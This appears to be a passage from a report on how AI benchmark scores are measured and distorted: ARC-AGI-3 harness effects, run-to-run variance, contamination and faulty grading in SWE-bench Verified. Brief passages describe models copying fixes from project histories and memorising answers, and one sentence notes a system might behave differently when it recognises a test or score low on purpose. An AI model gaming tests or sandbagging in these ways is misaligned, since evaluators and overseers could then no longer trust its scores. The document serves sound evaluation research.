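Several of the results contradict one another. The abstract gives the models' exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as close to zero, and in the next sentence as 100 per cent. The printed instructions tell the judge to give 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as GPT-4 on all four abilities under both scoring methods, but Reddy's conversion gives it an IQ of 85 and GPT-4 an IQ of 99.

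Reddy also presents a theorem that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human g and depends on correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and the way they divide text into pieces. Reddy does not derive this. Reddy assumes these causes and also assumes that no similar cause operates in people, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. The assumption about people isn't obviously true, since going to a good school helps people learn many subjects better at once.

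A second supposed theorem puts the probability that eight models all answer the same 50 questions correctly at about 10⁻¹²⁰. That calculation treats every answer as a coin toss, so it ignores the models' ability to answer the questions. It would give the same probability for eight adults all counting to 50 without a mistake, which most adults can do easily.

### The NeuroCognition tasks

Haznitrama and colleagues provide more useful evidence. Besides their factor analysis of 156 models, they built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use on people:

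- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which pattern completes it.
- In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and reopening boxes needlessly lowers the score.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches cards by shape, colour or number without being told which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

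Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested on text and image versions. The best models matched or exceeded the human results on text. Models generally did worse with images and on harder versions.

The scores need careful interpretation because a test can be hard for people and models for different reasons. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 on the box test without a record of their earlier moves and 0.98 with one, so most of the difficulty for them was remembering. The models keep nothing between turns, so the testers gave them a record of all their earlier moves, but several still scored close to zero on the hard image version.

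Haznitrama and colleagues infer that models struggle to work with information they already have. But much of GPT-5's difficulty seems to have come from reading the image. In one comparison, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the testers added text to the image, although the text contained no new information about the state of the game. A low score on this test, which probably indicates poor memory in a person, may instead result from a model's difficulty reading the image.

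The models did best at card sorting. On the image version, the weaker ones made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. They either stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had shown to be wrong.

Whether people or the best models appear to reason better on the matrices depends on which version the tester uses, although the picture and text versions were supposed to measure reasoning equally well. People got 81 per cent right with pictures but only 43 per cent with strings of symbols and multiple-choice answers. Models did better with the symbols, and GPT-5 got 54 per cent on that version. The human figure for symbols comes from only nine people and could easily be off by 13 points either way.

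### Achievement or intelligence?

A test that works the same way in people and machines can still mislead if one group has practised for it. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve goals that are new to the person or system. They call doing well on taught material achievement, and mastery after long practice expertise.

A student known as DD practised repeating digits for about 600 hours and reached 106 digits. The invented formula for digit recall would place DD 66 standard deviations above average. But such training hardly transfers to anything else. In another study, practice with digits didn't improve people's memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai argue that developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests, so high scores show "artificial achievement". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further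 and denies that human intelligence tests have any validity for machines, because the training data include many similar tests.

The AGI scores fit this view fairly well. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are the main things schools teach. It earned only 28 of the other 70.

People, like AI systems, learn things that help them on tests. The CHC model includes acquired knowledge among its broad abilities, and Gignac and Szodorai cite evidence that schooling may raise intelligence. A vocabulary test is informative about a person even though they had to learn every word on it, because someone who knows 35 of 40 words chosen from a dictionary has probably learned thousands of others. Someone who memorised those 40 words the night before may not have.

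The reply shows that learning alone doesn't invalidate a score, but not that a score is valid when a system has practised the test itself. In both cases, validity depends on how far the learning extends beyond the test questions. A tester could check this by giving DD letters instead of digits, or by giving a model problems that need the same ability in an unfamiliar form.

In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown more evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's later success on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence of intelligence as they define it, though outsiders don't know how much its training had prepared it for those games.

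## How much does a score change when the test is repeated or set up differently?

ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, and most of the difference came from the harness around the model. Scores can also change when the tester draws different questions, rewords the instructions or lets the system reason for longer, or when the system answers the same question differently on another day. A tester can average out the variation from the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers. But the tester also has to choose a harness and a level of reasoning effort, and averaging can't show which choice is right.

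### The luck of the draw

The standard error is the typical gap between a system's score on the questions drawn and what NIST calls its generalized accuracy, its success across the larger set of similar questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60 per cent on 100 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The score on the larger set that the questions were drawn from is usually within two standard errors of the test score, here between about 50 and 70 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

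The standard error formula is unreliable on very small tests. If a system gets all ten questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the system could still miss other questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that the usual confidence intervals fail on small benchmarks.

Testers can compare two systems more precisely if both take the same questions. Suppose A gets 60 out of 100 right and B gets 66. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be 6.8 points. But suppose they took the same test, were both right or both wrong on 90 questions, and only B was right on eight of the other ten. The standard error is then only 3.1 points, because a hard set of questions would have lowered both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general method, which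 uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each question.

### Asking the same questions again

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) separates this randomness from the luck of the draw:

variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Here μ is the system's average chance of success, σ is how much that chance varies between questions, n is the number of questions and k is the number of answers to each.

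Suppose μ is 0.6, σ is 0.4 and there are 100 questions. With one answer to each, the standard error is 4.9 points, as before. Ten answers to each reduce it to 4.1, but a million wouldn't bring it below 4.0, because repeating the same questions gives no information about questions outside the test. If the tester cares only about these 100 questions, the second term drops out, and collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to 0.9.

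*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured how much repeated runs can improve the precision of scores on a coding benchmark. Depending on the model, 59 to 95 per cent of the variance came from lasting differences between questions, so unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error by 3 to 23 per cent.

A long task has more points at which chance can change the result. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A system's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness in word choice. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and two systems are run once each, the difference between their scores has a standard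 deviation of 2.1 points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

Some randomness survives at zero temperature because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server is handling.

Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests work in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 all three times.

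Much of this variation disappears when the answers in a run are averaged. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between runs explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, because lucky and unlucky answers within a run mostly cancelled out. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for how each system usually did on each question, and most of that is probably individual answers changing from run to run.

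A tester should also check that the model produces a new reply each time a test is repeated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to mark the same answers three times. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were exact copies, because software between the tester and the models had stored the earlier replies and sent them again, which would have made the markers look perfectly consistent.

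### Average success and consistent success

An assistant that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts sounds dependable. If each attempt is independent, though, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. The calculation doesn't apply if the failures are all on one kind of task, as they are for system B here:

| System | Average success | Succeeds in all eight attempts at a task | Succeeds at least once in eight |
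|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| B: always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A mathematician who can check each proof might prefer A, because one success is enough. An airline that lets an assistant issue refunds without supervision would probably prefer B, and could send the tenth kind of request to its staff.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service requests from a benchmark called τ-bench. (Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 requests.) For each task, the consistency score is

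consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A would score 0.64 and system B would score 1. Five attempts are too few to measure this accurately, and the error makes erratic systems look steadier than they are. A model that succeeded by the toss of a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

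Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness to changes, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results into a single score. That score rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate improvement on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

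More capable models are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. But *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models varied less from one answer to the next on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The results may differ because a single reply leaves less room for different approaches than a long task does. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks and one harness for each benchmark, so their results are better evidence about the general pattern than about any one model.

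### Different words for the same request

Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five rewordings of every task. Some models did much worse on the rewordings, but most still performed well when a tool failed or returned its data in a new format. The latest models handled rewordings modestly better.

One measure of robustness to rewording divides the success rate on the reworded tasks by the original rate, with a maximum of 1. A model that falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. The measure can miss a good deal of sensitivity to wording, because a model that fails ten tasks it originally passed and passes ten it originally failed still scores 1.

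Wording can also change which model comes first. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who ranked models under different wordings of 25 tasks. They measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every wording gives the same order. Agreement was below 0.55 on ten of the tasks. On 15 tasks, at least one pair of wordings gave rankings that tended to run in opposite directions. The study dates from 2024, so current models may be less sensitive to wording, but a ranking based on one wording is still weak evidence when the models' scores are close.

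The effect of wording is hard to isolate because rewording a question can also change its meaning. For example, a flight that leaves at 1 a.m. is a "flight before noon" but may not be a "morning flight". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires rewordings to keep the task, the content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring the same. A model may also change its answer when asked the identical question again, and this random variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

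A tester can average scores over several fair rewordings, much as they average over questions. For settings such as temperature and scoring method, *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends showing how the score changes with the setting. The same advice makes sense for harnesses, because an average may not describe performance in any of them. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores average 81.3 per cent, which doesn't reflect how the model performs in either harness.

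### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

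ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
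| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, switching the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only about 3 in the adapter, where nearly every score is close to the maximum.

Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which seems odd. This may be because a model with its reasoning switched off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness lets it keep.

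The tests cost less when Astra reasoned more, because it finished the games in fewer moves. In the standard harness, the run cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $48,090 at medium effort. With the adapter, it cost $17,332 at maximum effort and $19,285 at medium effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

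ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run rather than an average, so its results can't show whether 99.9 per cent at high effort is really better than 98.6 per cent at maximum effort. But chance can't explain the gap between the two harnesses. The standard error of a 62.7 per cent average over 55 games would be about 6.5 points even if every game had scored either 0 or 100. Both harnesses were also tested on the same games, so an easy set would have raised both scores.

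On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent, which is a very large improvement. TNW points out that this is the fair comparison, although many people compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored on a different harness.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with a single column for ARC-AGI-3. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which is far above any score Astra got in the standard harness. It also lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, a score that Faisal reports also came from a provider adapter.

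### The same model at 13, 38 and 95 per cent

OpenAI had investigated Sol's low score in July. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

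OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, compaction and one that keeps Sol's reasoning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games.

Other harnesses raised the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves.

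| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Hidden | 7.8% |
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Harness by Zeng and colleagues | Public | 95.35% |

The last score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and kept the higher result. If a system scored 60 or 100 on each game with equal chance, its average would be 80. Rerunning every game that scored 60 and keeping the better result would raise the average to 90, even though the system had not improved. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves.

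NVIDIA reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, scored 100 per cent on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. ARC Prize had given Claude Opus 5 about 30 per cent. AVO has a memory that persists between conversations and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

NVIDIA's headline presents this as a rise from 30 to 100 per cent, but its text warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The two tests used different reasoning settings as well as different software. AVO also played only the public games, which anyone can study in advance. It isn't clear whether those games are easier. ARC Prize's technical report says they are, and Sol scored higher on them, but the current testing policy calls them harder than the hidden set used for commercial models.

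NVIDIA's tests of another agent, NOOA, show more clearly what helps, because NVIDIA changed one part at a time. With GPT-5.5, using NOOA's memory system instead of notes kept in files added 11.8 points. Giving the agent a skill added 8.5 points. The full agent scored 50.2 per cent, while the same model had scored 0.4 per cent in ARC Prize's test.

### Is a common harness fair?

ARC Prize wants all models to be tested the same way. If each company used its own harness (the software around the model), a higher score could reflect better engineering of the harness. A minimal harness also exposes weaknesses that a good one would hide, such as a model's failure to write down what it will need later.

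OpenAI argues that when a test harness discards a model's memory of its earlier reasoning, the score reflects the harness rather than the model. OpenAI trains its models to build on that reasoning and its products preserve it, so a test without it measures performance under a condition that users of those products don't face.

ARC Prize's own policy partly supports OpenAI. It aims to give people and machines the same procedure, and the people who played these games could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Using identical software for every model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a model trained to rely on its reasoning loses more when the software discards that reasoning.

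If models are tested with company-specific features, a difference between two companies' scores may come from how well each company manages its model's memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would allow general settings that are open to every customer but exclude harnesses built for the benchmark. He said that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

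His rule allows OpenAI's two settings and excludes the harness by Zeng and colleagues. It is less clear whether the rule allows AVO. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up software for graphics chips, but took several ideas for AVO's game interface from VISTA, a harness that other developers had applied to ARC-AGI-3.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, where it has the same minimal interface as its competitors and must choose its own notes. It scored 99.9 per cent with memory features that OpenAI offers its customers. The higher score is the better estimate of the model's capability. The standard harness is a good starting point for comparing models from different companies, but a low score there doesn't show that a model can't learn the games.

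Ideally, testers would run every model in every harness. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* introduces AlphaDiana, a system that lets them vary the model and the harness separately. The resulting scores would show whether a harness helps all models about equally or changes how they rank.

### Generalisability theory

Educational researchers have a method for analysing such scores, called generalisability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory puts all random error into one term, while generalisability theory divides it by source. The tester gives several systems the same tasks under several conditions, such as different wordings, then calculates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source.

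In this invented example, the variances are in squared percentage points for a single task under a single condition:

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Some systems are better overall | 100 |
| Tasks | Some tasks are harder for every system | 400 |
| Conditions | Some wordings raise every system's score | 50 |
| Systems × tasks | Systems are good at different tasks | 300 |
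| Systems × conditions | A wording helps some systems more than others | 40 |
| Remainder | Chance and more complicated combinations | 600 |

The tester wants to detect the 100 for systems. Differences between tasks or conditions that affect every system equally don't change the ranking, provided that all the systems face the same ones. The last three rows can change it. With 100 tasks and one wording, their combined error is

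300/100 + 40/1 + 600/100 = 49

The generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the systems' share of the total, or 100/(100 + 49) = 0.67. Using 1,000 tasks would raise it only to 0.71, because the 40 for systems × conditions doesn't shrink when the tester adds tasks. Keeping 100 tasks and using four wordings would raise it to 0.87.

A tester who makes a claim about the level of a score, such as "this system completes 80 per cent of bookings", must also count the variance from tasks and conditions, which can be large. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the choice of benchmark accounted for 43 to 46 per cent of the variation in scores.

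Anand applied the theory to benchmarks on which one language model judges other models' replies, using 350,000 judgments and treating the judges as the conditions. On MT-Bench, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge from a panel of nine, however many questions the tester used. With the six most up-to-date judges, the limit was 0.798, just below the usual target of 0.8. Judges favoured different systems, and adding questions couldn't cancel out those differences.

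With 30 questions and one judge, Anand could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements sampled from published papers was smaller, at 0.28 points. Asking judges to choose between two replies instead of marking each one raised the limit to 0.986, but the reply shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. Testers can balance this out by showing each pair in both orders.

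The theory can't determine which conditions a tester should include. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), it estimates how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Two polite rewordings of a flight request are probably equally acceptable. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether a harness that discards reasoning is equally acceptable, and a larger experiment wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

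Readers often lack the information to do any of these calculations. Anand checked 628 papers and found that only about one in five or six said whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

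## What makes a score wrong even when it is stable?

Repeating a test doesn't reveal an error that is the same every time. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports one such error in a popular testing program. When given the official solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the program marked only about 70 per cent of them correct.

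### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a system's true ability is 50 per cent, meaning that it can solve half of all questions of a certain kind. If it has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of a benchmark's questions and solves half of the rest, its score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A faulty grader or a wrong answer key has the opposite effect:

| Fault | Score of a system with 50% ability |
|---|---|
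| None | 50% |
| The system has memorised 20% of the answers | 60% |
| The grader rejects every correct answer to 20% of the questions | 40% |
| Both, on different questions | 50% |

In the last row the score is right by accident, and a tester who repaired only the grader would make it less accurate.

Memorised answers raise the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones. Suppose one system can solve 50 per cent of a test's questions without memorisation and another can solve 90 per cent. If both had memorised the answers to the same 20 per cent of the questions, they would score 60 and 92 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 32.

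### Test questions in the training data

The internet text in models' training data includes many benchmark questions and their answers. Testers call this contamination, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith.

It is hard to tell how much contamination has raised a particular score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study that found a gap of 32 to 62.5 per cent between models' results on the programming questions most like their training data and those least like it. But questions that resemble a lot of existing text may also be easier.

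*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided this problem by contaminating models on purpose. It used 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible values, and nobody could work out the right one without a private record. Singh trained two copies of each model on the records for different halves of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Copies that hadn't seen the answer scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Seeing it added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Testers can't use these figures to correct real scores, because the copies saw each record 64 times in training and reasoning didn't help with the tasks.

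Testers often check for memorisation by rewording the questions. If a model's score falls, it may have memorised the answers, but a steady score doesn't rule memorisation out. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Ten copies made little difference and about a hundred brought scores to their ceiling, but the whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems. In Singh's experiment, almost all of the gain remained after rewording. The results may differ because Schaeffer's models had to reproduce entire solutions, while Singh's much larger models needed to remember only one fact per task.

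A fall in score can also have other causes. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026), six leading models scored an average of 7.0 points lower on MMLU questions when the wording became indirect, and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. The indirect questions may have been harder, and the 100 questions covered six subjects, so each subject had only about 17.

Developers can also raise a score without any leaked questions by training on imitations of a test, as probably happened with the ARC grid puzzles. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process, in which researchers keep the techniques that improve results on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, so their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. Models did much worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals. Bean and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination, but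 this gradual selection of methods could also cause it.

### What SWE-bench Verified tests

SWE-bench Verified has had both contamination and faulty grading. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem, usually a bug, and the project's code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem. It passes if the tests for that problem succeed and every test that already worked still does. The model never sees these tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those that seemed unfair.

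*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow part of programming. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90 per cent of them in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

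| What the engineers found | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 40.6% |

In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name will fail. In another, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes although the task describes only one bug.

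OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's reference number.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced it.

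The audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no system could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent on 1 September 2026. A model with that score must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks. It may have passed some by guessing what the project's programmers would have done, and the auditors may have judged some tasks too harshly. But memory of the original fixes is a likely explanation for many of the others.

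### How many tasks are really faulty?

Other estimates of the share of faulty tasks are lower. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark was faulty. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that the grader had rejected. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected fix on only one of 27 tasks.

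These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a fix that worked, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the fix. A maintainer may turn down a working fix because it is badly written. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are most likely. METR's sample had only 27 tasks, so its result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the 5 to 10 per cent estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

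### Passing without solving the problem

METR's main finding was that the grader is too lenient by maintainers' standards. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their benchmark score on average.

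Some of the rejected fixes were just untidy, but others broke different code or failed to solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The score therefore overestimates how many bugs a model will fix to a maintainer's satisfaction at the first attempt, but doesn't necessarily overestimate what the model could do with some guidance.

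A system can also look up the answer. Programming projects keep a history of every change, and that history may include the fix the model is supposed to write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from such histories. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access to prevent this.

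In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the problems were familiar, but human reviewers also found that 9.4 per cent of the tasks had tests that would let an incomplete fix pass. Removing all the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a system's score.

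### Limits on time and money

If a test stops after two hours, a system that needs three hours for a fifth of the tasks will fail those tasks every time. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its harness and test environment for SWE-bench Verified and changed its limits on how much text a model could read and write. Scores rose significantly, but Epoch AI made all the changes together, so we can't tell how much the old limits had lowered them. Models now hit the limits only when something goes badly wrong, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

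A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or score low on purpose if it has a reason to.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Companies can mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only the best ones. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, measures each score with a standard error of 2 points, and publishes the highest. On average, that score will be about 3 points too high. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later renamed LMArena.

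Repeating the test would expose this kind of luck, because the chosen version would usually do worse the second time. Repeating it wouldn't expose a company's choice of a benchmark or harness that favoured its model. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) notes that companies had published too little about how they ran their tests for a comparison of their early September 2026 coding scores to mean much. Those scores seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind.

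Outsiders can check even less when a company uses its own benchmark. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1 per cent on an internal coding test. OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models and did not describe the tasks.

### A good score with the wrong name

A benchmark with fair questions and a sound grader may still measure something other than what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2 per cent defined what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting.

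These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two of them read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only major conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies released on their own.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the results of 53 models to check whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The results often didn't fit this pattern. A strong general factor could explain that even if every test were well designed, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for one.

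The researchers also found that two benchmarks tended to agree more if they used the same format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model. Sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as measuring the same concept, and the general factor is a less convincing explanation for this result. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be reasoning badly.

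Kearns suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate of ability than any one of them. This works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but errors from a shared source, such as a common format or leaked questions, don't average out.

### Hidden and fresh questions

Hiding the questions is the most direct way to prevent memorisation. But developers can still train on imitations of them, as with the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, and hidden questions are harder for outsiders to check. Brand and Denain could examine the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because the tasks were public. OpenAI suggests protecting published questions with a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the questions from training data. Both precautions depend on developers' cooperation.

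Testers can also keep writing new questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model was trained. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. Rewording old questions takes less work, but Singh's results suggest that it can leave much of the effect of contamination. New questions can also repeat the faults of earlier ones. SWE-Bench Pro was newer than SWE-bench Verified, but it also took tasks and tests from the history of real projects, and many of the tests were again too strict.

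### Audits and clearer claims

Audits can find faulty graders, but which faults they find depends on what the auditors choose to review, so a good audit would sample both failures and passes. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject good answers but not tests that accept bad ones. METR mostly reviewed fixes that had passed, where overly lenient tests show up.

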